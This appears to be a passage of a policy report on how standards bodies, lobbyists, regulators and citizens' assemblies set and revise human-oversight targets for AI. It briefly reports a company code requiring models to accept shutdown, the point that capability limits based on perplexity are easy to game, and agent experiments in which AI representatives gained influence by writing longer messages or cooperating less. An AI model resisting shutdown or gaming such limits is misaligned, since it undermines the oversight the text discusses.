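The first difficulty is that people disagree about how much human control the public interest requires. A stated target helps because anyone can see when a rule falls short of, say, 20%. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no such number for most systems, so a committee could settle on very weak oversight without departing from any agreed level.

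### Standards bodies: companies in the room

Companies don't need to lobby a standards committee from outside, because their employees can join it. The most detailed public count for JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, which the campaign group published in January 2025. It identified 143 members:

| Background | People | Share |
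|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have only one person on it. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

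The researchers had to identify members by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list. They added a few names from conference pages and other people's posts. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name, and the European Commission put the true membership at over 200. If there were exactly 200 members and all 143 names were correct, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their expertise, so the search may have found a larger share of them than of other members.

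In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". But by February 2026 it was telling the European Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

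The membership may have changed, or those who answered the questionnaire may not have been typical. "Independents" could also include some of the consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with companies. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a members-only platform. The European Commission says that even there, the list of experts shows which national body appointed each person but not who employs them.

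The Commission's defence of an industry majority is partly right. A committee on human oversight needs engineers who know, for example, whether software can hide its answer until an official has decided. This is a good reason for companies to take part, but it doesn't explain why they should have a majority.

Large companies can also have more influence than a headcount suggests. National standards bodies have the votes, and a firm with offices in several countries can join the body in each one. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to share a line manager. The group found that only two of the 89 members of Britain's national AI committee came from civil society, and that 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations,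 although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee has agreed. Much of this testimony is anonymous and comes from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, but the national membership figures are easier to check.

Groups outside industry have some influence too. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for part of this work. On average, the trade unions receive €366,000 a year for their work on standards of all kinds, and the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million.

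A dispute over quality management better shows whether industry gets its way. An expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees said large US technology companies had pushed Europe to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the European project. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act. JTC 21 went through it line by line and departed from it where European law required something different.

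Industry therefore tried to shape the standard and largely failed, at least on this point. Companies also had an innocent motive, since following one standard worldwide is cheaper than following two. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was part of the aim.

### What the Ombudsman did and didn't decide

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission let private bodies write these standards without enough openness or balance. In April 2026 she asked the Commission for a meeting. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice's ruling on public access to finished standards had left open whether people could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

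On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to use its means of making the bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Her office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

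The decision favors the Commission but does not settle whether industry has captured JTC 21. Maladministration concerns how an EU institution does its own job, so Anjinho could clear the Commission without deciding whether companies dominate a private committee or have weakened a particular clause.

Her request for openness matters more for detecting capture. To show that industry caused a rule to change, researchers need to know who proposed each change and who they worked for. Under the committee's current code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and consultants don't have to name their clients publicly.

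Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to publishing their employers and clients. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would widen participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times. This could reduce the largest companies' influence but would still leave much of the work to industry.

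### Regulators and legislatures: more money, more visible

AI companies mostly have to influence legislators and regulators from outside. Four sources give figures that suggest the scale of this effort in the United States: Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give any directly to candidates.

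| What they counted | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once | 2025 | Over 3,500, or one in four | Public Citizen |
| Payments to Washington lobbyists for AI work | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic together | Second quarter of 2026 | $3.17 million | The Next Web |
| AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats | 2026 elections | $79 million | Stan |

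The number of AI lobbyists rose by nearly 170% in three years, and spending on lobbying is also growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

Most AI lobbyists don't work for AI developers. In 2025, only 30% worked for software and services companies, and many of the rest worked for industries that use AI, such as health care and finance. An insurer that wants software to refuse claims has as much reason to oppose a human-control target as the company that sells the software.

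Money seems to buy access more reliably than votes. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When offices learned that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment didn't test whether any meeting changed a law.

Former officials can also sell access. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator earned about 24% less once that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for the connection as well as for expertise. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus now heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence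 Committee, works there too, and OpenAI is a client. These cases don't show how common such moves are or whether they weaken any rules.

### What $79 million bought

AI companies and investors wanted different things from the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, favours light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

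The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks then became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where money can hardly change who wins but may earn a new legislator's goodwill. Its largest spending on a competitive race, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

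These results count against the idea that AI companies can simply buy Congress. By the end of November, Congress had not passed the national override that Leading the Future wants. But an election is a poor test of influence over details. Stigler expected the public to lose when each person's loss is small and hard to see. A looser definition of "re-decided" is much harder for voters to see than data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night.

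Funding on both sides helps somewhat, because each network has a reason to expose what the other is doing, but it doesn't ensure that anyone speaks for claimants or patients. A company that supports regulation may be sincere and still prefer rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

Colorado shows how hard it is to prove capture even when industry gets much of what it wants. The state narrowed its AI law after xAI sued, which moved policy towards what the company wanted. But the governor and the federal government had also wanted changes, and someone who thought the original law unworkable would deny that the rewrite went against the public interest.

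### The quieter route through regulators

A company that fails to get a weaker target from legislators can try again with the regulator that fills in the details. Fewer people watch the regulator's decisions, and the regulator often depends on the company for data. In Utah's acne pilot, the company proposed the first version of its own oversight rules. But the state has since tightened the rules for a similar pilot, which suggests that its regulator is not fully captured.

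Personal ties are a further concern. In June 2026 the European Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. The Good Lobby objects in *The 1st EU’s AI envoy has a conflict of interest* that Siemens lobbied to narrow the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that centre-left members of the European Parliament also questioned the choice.

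The Commission answered that Snabe would suspend his role on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. It had also prepared safeguards for his return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). In September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry because she wanted the Commission to reply to a letter from four campaign groups, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). That is a much narrower matter than whether the appointment was proper. An envoy doesn't set standards or targets, so the case is better evidence of how close the Commission is to industry than of a rule being changed in industry's favour.

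Governments can limit such conflicts with waiting periods and declarations of interest. The Ombudsman published guidelines on both in April 2026 after examining how 15 EU agencies handle moves into the private sector. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) describes the inquiry. Long waiting periods may deter people who understand AI from taking public jobs, because they would be kept out of industry for years afterwards.

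### Assemblies: hard to pack, easier to steer

Suppose 5% of adults have ties to the AI industry. A purely random group of 100 adults would include five of them on average. The chance of drawing exactly k of them is C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100. Adding this up from k = 20 to k = 100 shows that a group would give them a fifth or more of the votes only about once in ten million draws.

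Real assemblies are less secure because people can decline the invitation. If 20% of people with industry ties accepted and only 5% of everyone else did, people with ties would make up about 17% of the volunteers. A random sample of 100 volunteers would then include at least 20 people with ties more than one time in four. Organisers can deal with this fairly easily by asking volunteers about their employer and limiting places for people with a stake in the result.

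A lottery is independent only if the people running it follow the rules. In 2018 the polling firm Red C, which recruited members for the Irish assembly, found that an employee had brought in seven replacement members through personal contacts. They joined after the votes on abortion, so they did not affect those results. No company is known to have been behind the improper recruitment.

Members are also harder to reward than politicians or officials. They don't need campaign money, and few will go on to lobby their former colleagues. But a company that wants a low target has several ways to influence an assembly without approaching a single member:

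- **The question.** An assembly on the benefits agency might be asked how AI can speed up decisions while "keeping people involved". Members could answer it in full without ever discussing how many refusals a person should re-decide.
- **The witnesses.** The software company may be the only source of data on how often its product makes mistakes. If it supplies the figures and the speaker who explains them, a critic on the same panel can do little more than express doubt.
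- **The facilitators.** A facilitator hired by an interested company could sway members as the partisan moderators in Spada and Vreeland's experiment did, perhaps without meaning to, for example by moving on quickly when members ask about costs to claimants.
- **The funding.** Whoever pays can decide which assemblies happen at all. The AI companies that sponsored forums on chatbots and agents chose to ask about principles and uses, and never had to commission one on whether they should sell a product.

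A company can also wait until the assembly's members have gone home and then lobby against their proposals. The French climate convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government's law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. The French research group Observatoire des multinationales reported in 2021 that airlines, carmakers and other industries had lobbied against the convention's proposals. The government also had reasons to protect air travel during the pandemic, so lobbying may not explain the whole change. Because the convention had proposed a number, anyone could see how far the government had moved from it.

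Legislators can reduce these risks by having a panel of people with opposing interests approve the question and the witnesses, and by funding the assembly with public money. They can't stop companies from lobbying afterwards, but they can require ministers to explain in public any change to the level the assembly recommended.

### When companies set the limits themselves

Companies can also write rules for their own AI without waiting for a public body. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised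 version to guide development from 2027.

The code is more demanding than some laws, but it ranks priorities and doesn't set a level of human influence. A Microsoft model could comply with it fully while deciding all 100,000 of the benefits agency's refusals, as long as someone could switch the model off. Stigler's theory hardly applies, because Microsoft wrote the code and can change it, and an industry doesn't need to capture rules it already controls.

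Such codes can also influence public rules. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards committees often start with a blank page and ask for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can frame the discussion. A company also spends less to comply with a standard close to its own code. Microsoft, whose staff have led several national delegations, would be well placed to offer its definition of human control.

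At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something more like a numerical limit. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words, or pieces of words, the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

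perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that companies agreed not to go below until they had shown their safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could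 stay within the limit while its AI became far more capable.

Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his objections don't depend on that. Competition helped here, because a rival with its own data found weaknesses within days that most outsiders would have struggled to demonstrate. It helps less when the companies share an interest. Both companies would probably prefer a limit they can negotiate to one somebody else imposes, and a limit agreed among the leading firms could also make it harder for new firms to catch up.

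The dispute shows why the companies being measured should not choose the indicator, although neither company was proposing a human-control target. Perplexity measures what AI can do, not how much influence people keep. OpenAI's published record of its progress measures how well its models predict the company's own code. Outsiders can't repeat the test without that code, but if OpenAI released it, any company could train on it and make its models' perplexity look better. An independent body could avoid both problems by keeping a secret test text and running every company's models on it.

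## Which route can revise a target as AI changes?

A human-control target can fail because it stays fixed after the facts have changed. Suppose the software at the invented benefits agency improved until only 0.5% of its refusals were wrong, instead of 5%. Officials who re-decided 20% of refusals would still spend 10,000 hours a year on them, but would correct only 80 mistakes, or one for every 125 hours of work. A target can also fail because somebody lowers it each time performance falls short. English hospitals once had to deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours. Ministers cut this to 95% in 2010, and after hospitals had missed the new target for years, the health service set interim goals of 76% for March 2024 and 78% for March 2025.

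Legislatures can revise rules fastest when they want to, though the main recent example in AI law is a postponement. Standards bodies have been slow, and most citizens' assemblies disband before anything needs revising. No government is known to have revised a human-control target, so the evidence comes from AI rules and from targets in other fields.

### How long each route has taken

| Case | Start | Finish | Months |
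|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Act standard, on quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | Legal force, October 2026 | 41 |
| Human-oversight standard | The same request | Still a draft in mid-November 2026 | 42 so far |
| US limit on fine particles | EPA decides to reconsider it, June 2021 | Lower limit, February 2024 | 32 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | 39 |
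| Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 |
| Irish assembly on abortion | Parliament's resolution, July 2016 | Report, June 2017; parliamentary committee's response, December 2017 | 11 and 17 |
| French climate convention | Prime minister's mandate, July 2019 | Proposals and the president's response, June 2020 | 11 |

The comparison is rough, because amending a law is easier than writing a new one. The AI Act took about as long as its first standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date that standard gained legal force. The two assemblies were quick partly because they only had to make recommendations. Turning these into law took another year in Ireland and 14 months in France.

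### The fast track for AI standards

The Commission's first request for AI standards set a deadline of April 2025. A replacement request moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials. The presentation attributes the delay partly to the time that consensus takes and to the many experts who were new to writing standards. Some of the delay therefore came from letting more people take part.

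In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, approved two shortcuts. If a draft passes its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. For six of the most delayed drafts, a small group of experts already active in the AI committee, JTC 21, would finish the text before the larger working groups gave final comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as "exceptional and temporary".

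When a draft skips the formal vote, the committee doesn't incorporate comments from the enquiry until the next version. Suppose a commenter noticed that a clause let officials see the software's answer before deciding a case. The flawed version could gain legal force while the committee worked on the correction, unless the Commission spotted the problem first.

Bertuzzi's *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (2025) reported that many of the experts objected. A day later, the leaders of several AI standards asked for the consensus process to be reinstated, arguing that handpicked drafting groups broke the standards bodies' own rules (letter summarised in MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, data sets and bias as the subjects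 of the fast-tracked drafts, so they probably included the text on human oversight. According to ETUC, the committee's chair then took the concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the decision.

The objection is stronger for human oversight than for most subjects. A small group may well write a clearer text on how to log a system's actions. But if the text also settles what people are owed, broad agreement on it is a large part of the reason to accept it.

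So far the shortcuts have saved little time. The quality-management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, so it still needed a formal vote. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) confirms that it passed. ETUC had expected the enquiry on human oversight to open on 23 January 2026, but the German edition of the draft came out in August. Danish Standards expected the drafts on bias and data quality to go out for consultation only in September. An enquiry usually takes about three months, so those two enquiries would run almost to the end of the year.

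From early 2027, CEN and CENELEC will make a version of the 2025 shortcut their usual procedure. They will normally publish any European standard straight after a successful enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The committee must first consider every comment, and it must hold a formal vote if it makes technical changes. This is safer than the 2025 shortcut, but it gives a committee in a hurry a reason to leave a flaw for the next version, because correcting it now would mean another vote.

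Speeding up one set of standards can also hold up others. In September 2025 the technical boards postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiries on the requested standards. A committee in that position would struggle to respond if a new kind of AI made its oversight rules outdated.

### Eight months to postpone a duty

The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems would have started. These include the Article 14 duty to make human oversight possible. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they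 will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus changed when companies must provide oversight but not how much they must provide. Still, it resembles lowering a target because practice has slipped. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons "the delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities, neither of which made AI safer or human control over it less important.

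The best defence of the delay is that, without it, companies would have had to meet a vague duty without knowing what would satisfy it. That is a fair reason, but the delay will have lasting effects. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that system without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities, so the benefits agency's software would eventually have to comply.

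The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it decided that standards and other tools were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this trigger and kept the two latest dates as fixed start dates.

They were probably right to prefer dates. Company employees help write the standards, so the trigger would have let some firms that gained from a delay help cause it. The latest dates would have limited the delay, but a trigger works better when it depends on something the people it binds can't control.

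### Tools for revising a target

Delegated acts let the Commission change parts of an EU law without passing a new one, unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use them to add uses to the high-risk list, which extends Article 14 to those uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* requires a new use to fall within an area already on the list, such as employment, and to pose a comparable risk of harm. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

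The Omnibus created another such power, in a provision reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts on AI in certain regulated products. These acts can limit duties such as human oversight where product law gives equal protection, but again they may not reduce protection overall. It is hard to check whether a change to the oversight duty reduces protection, because Article 14 mostly sets no level of oversight to compare against.

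A rule with an expiry date lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A human-control target with an expiry date could disappear in the same way. It would be safer to put the expiry date on permission to automate, as Utah did with its one-year pilot of AI prescribing, so that human review returns if nobody acts.

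Scheduled reviews leave a rule in force while somebody examines it. Ireland's 2018 abortion law required the health minister to start a review within three years. Marie O'Shea, the barrister who led it, recommended in 2023 that the three-day wait should no longer be mandatory. The lower house didn't vote to remove the requirement until June 2026. The review gave legislators evidence, but nothing obliged them to act on it by a deadline.

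A review trigger can respond sooner, because it depends on events instead of the calendar. If UK inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the finance minister to explain why and say what the Bank will do about it. Inflation passed 11% in October 2022 and the governor wrote several such letters, but the government kept the target at 2%. Requiring an explanation like this is a good model for a benefits agency that falls behind with its reviews.

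Legislators can also make a target harder to lower than to raise. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country's new climate plan should go further than its last one, and a country can strengthen its current plan at any time. The United States has still left the agreement twice. A rule that never let human control go down would also cause trouble, because the agency would have to keep spending 125 hours on each correction. Lowering the target should therefore remain possible but take more evidence and time than raising it.

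### A trigger rule for the benefits agency

With the software's original error rate of 5%, officials at the invented agency overturn 4% of the refusals they re-decide. A trigger rule for the 20% target could read:

1. Every quarter, an outside auditor publishes the share of refusals that officials re-decided and the share of those that they overturned. The auditor also hides 200 extra files with known errors among the officials' cases and publishes how many errors they caught.
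2. A review starts if officials overturn fewer than 2% or more than 6% of refusals for two quarters in a row. It also starts if the agency replaces the software or uses it for a new kind of claim.
3. The regulator publishes its evidence and recommends a level within 120 days. The legislature votes within the next 60 days.
4. The target stays at 20% until the legislature changes it.
5. The legislature can raise the target by one majority vote. It can lower the target only if officials caught at least 70% of the hidden errors in each of the last two quarters, and only by two votes at least six months apart.
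6. If officials re-decide fewer than 20% of refusals, automatic refusals stop until they catch up. A backlog or a shortage of staff does not start a review.

Officials re-decide about 5,000 refusals a quarter, so the overturn rate has a margin of sampling error of about half a percentage point. A fall from 4% to below 2% would almost certainly reflect a real change, but the change could be in how officials review refusals rather than in the software. If officials started seeing the software's answer before deciding, and caught only one error in five, they would overturn 1% of refusals and the software would appear four times as accurate.

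The hidden files guard against this mistake. Airport security uses a similar check, projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. If officials normally catch 80% of errors, the chance that they would catch fewer than 70% of 200 hidden errors through bad luck is well under one in a thousand.

The rule takes about a year to get from the first unusual quarter to a vote, and lowering the target takes at least six months more. New AI models come out faster than that, but new software triggers a review without waiting for two quarters of results. Meanwhile, officials keep checking 20% of refusals.

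The rule responds only to errors and changes in software. People might come to care more or less about having a person decide their case, even if the error rate stayed the same. Somebody would have to ask them again to find out.

### Assemblies that don't disband

Most citizens' assemblies cannot revise their own work. The Irish assembly that chose a 12-week limit for abortion had disbanded long before parliament reconsidered the three-day wait.

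East Belgium, home to Belgium's roughly 80,000 German speakers, set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019. A citizens' council of 24 people, who each serve for 18 months, chooses topics and convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 residents chosen by lot. Politicians have to respond to the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. The council then tracks the recommendations, and politicians report back on progress. Early assemblies dealt with nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing.

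Paris created a permanent citizens' assembly in 2021, with 100 residents who are chosen by lot and replaced regularly. Its members can draft bills for the city council, which adopted the first one, on homelessness, in July 2024.

Neither system is known to have reopened an earlier assembly's recommendations and changed them. East Belgium comes closer, because its council keeps track of old recommendations as well as choosing new topics. But checking whether politicians have kept a promise doesn't establish whether the promise is still the right one. A legislature could have a permanent council reassess old recommendations too, by requiring it to convene a new assembly whenever a review trigger is met.

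A new assembly might choose a different level by chance. Suppose 45% of the public want officials to re-decide 5% of refusals or fewer, another 20% want 20%, and the rest want more, so the median is 20%. In a random assembly of 100, there is about a 13% chance that more than half the members want 5% or less, which would cut the target from 20% to 5% or less even though public opinion hadn't changed. If the target moved only when at least 60 members wanted it lower, the chance of this happening would fall to about one in 500, but the assembly would miss some small but real shifts in opinion.

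### Landemore's three tiers

An assembly still needs the better part of a year. In August 2026 Landemore proposed using AI to get a first answer sooner, in a global consultation with three tiers:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Within months, the models turn the answers into an interim draft, showing where regions disagree.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
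3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The plan would produce a set of principles with moral but not legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore would start with the companies because no government or international body has such direct contact with so many people. As evidence that the first tier could work, she cites a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. All of them used Anthropic's own model, so the exercise is better evidence of speed than of representativeness.

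The main advantage of tiers for revising a target is that people would have an early answer and could improve it if time allowed. If AI developed faster than expected, they would at least have the first tier.

### Does AI-assisted deliberation work?

Tests of AI facilitators give the second tier some support. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which participants rated online discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments, but it notes that research on these effects is still limited. In *Agora* (2026), an experiment with 44 students, those who used the full version of a consensus-finding tool reported understanding other people's perspectives better and acknowledged them better in their written statements. This result is encouraging,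 but the sample is small and the students were practising a skill rather than making policy.

AI can also make the process much shorter. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a 2023 virtual assembly of British residents in which researchers used a system called the Habermas Machine. Groups of four or five people wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted four statements of common ground. The participants criticised these, and the system revised them. Each round took about 15 minutes, so the assembly covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions.

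The Irish members' five weekends on one subject included hearing from experts and advocates, a stage the virtual assembly left out. If people's views change most while they take in information, as the Australian rainforest jurors' views did, the virtual assembly saved much of its time by cutting the most influential stage. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should make information easier to get but should not try to speed up thinking.

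The first tier has a different risk because AI models would have to summarise millions of answers. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automatic summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. In one of his invented examples, 200 out of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary lists them under "community impact" or omits them. A summary of a consultation on the agency's target could lose the views of refused claimants in the same way.

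### Agents that stand in for citizens

Some researchers would go further and let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where agents already do this. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea on 746 Americans, who divided budgets between priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods and rated their satisfaction with each:

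| Method | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then speaks for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| One AI model interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Having an agent closed about half the gap between the lowest and highest ratings. On a longer questionnaire, it closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Most people still preferred to speak for themselves. The researchers, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

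The experiment can't show whether agents could replace an assembly, because nobody discussed anything with another human. It suggests that agents could agree too easily. In an earlier version, the agents wrote policies in words and agreed at the first opportunity, so the researchers introduced a fixed budget to bring out real disagreement. Human assemblies also agree more readily on principles than on a level.

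Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence on the budget if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than the others, and those built on a model from the French company Mistral had less. If agents set a limit on AI in this way, a citizen's influence would depend partly on which company's product represented them. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

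Agents may also represent some people better than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on "digital twins" of citizens, finds that the twins improve estimates of what a population wants when only a small share of it has answered, but that their accuracy varies between citizens. In a related test, agents representing lawmakers produced statements with a wider range of views than official party communications, and most of that gain went to parties of the left and centre.

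Agents are especially poorly suited to revising a target. An agent built from someone's 2026 interview could report what that person thought in 2026, but people would be asked again in 2028 because AI had changed and their views might have too. Relying on old interviews could therefore keep a target fixed after the facts had changed. Fresh interviews would reduce this problem, but people would still not take part in the discussion that might change their views. Letting agents choose how much influence people should keep would also mean giving up some of that influence.

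### Whose values would shape the limits?

Landemore raises the main objection to her own plan, which is that AI models have values of their own and a few companies control them. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed. A draft written by such models could present one narrow outlook as the world's opinion. The companies that own the models would also be running a consultation on limits to their own products.

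Part of her answer is to design the process so that several models could argue over the draft, leaving a record of the positions they took and abandoned, and researchers could look inside the models for signs of bias. She accepts that this would not be enough, because the same few companies would still control the models, and the models' arguments might miss much of the range of human views. Her main answer is the later tiers, in which people check the draft and can replace it. She compares the first draft to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected.

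The comparison also shows how long correction can take. The US Constitution took effect in 1789 but did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. A first draft can last because companies and governments build on it, and because the people it leaves out have little power to change it.

An expiry date would strengthen her answer. The first tier's draft could lapse after, say, 18 months unless an assembly of people had confirmed or rewritten it. A company that liked the models' draft would then have a reason to help the assembly meet on time.

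## How can the routes share the work?

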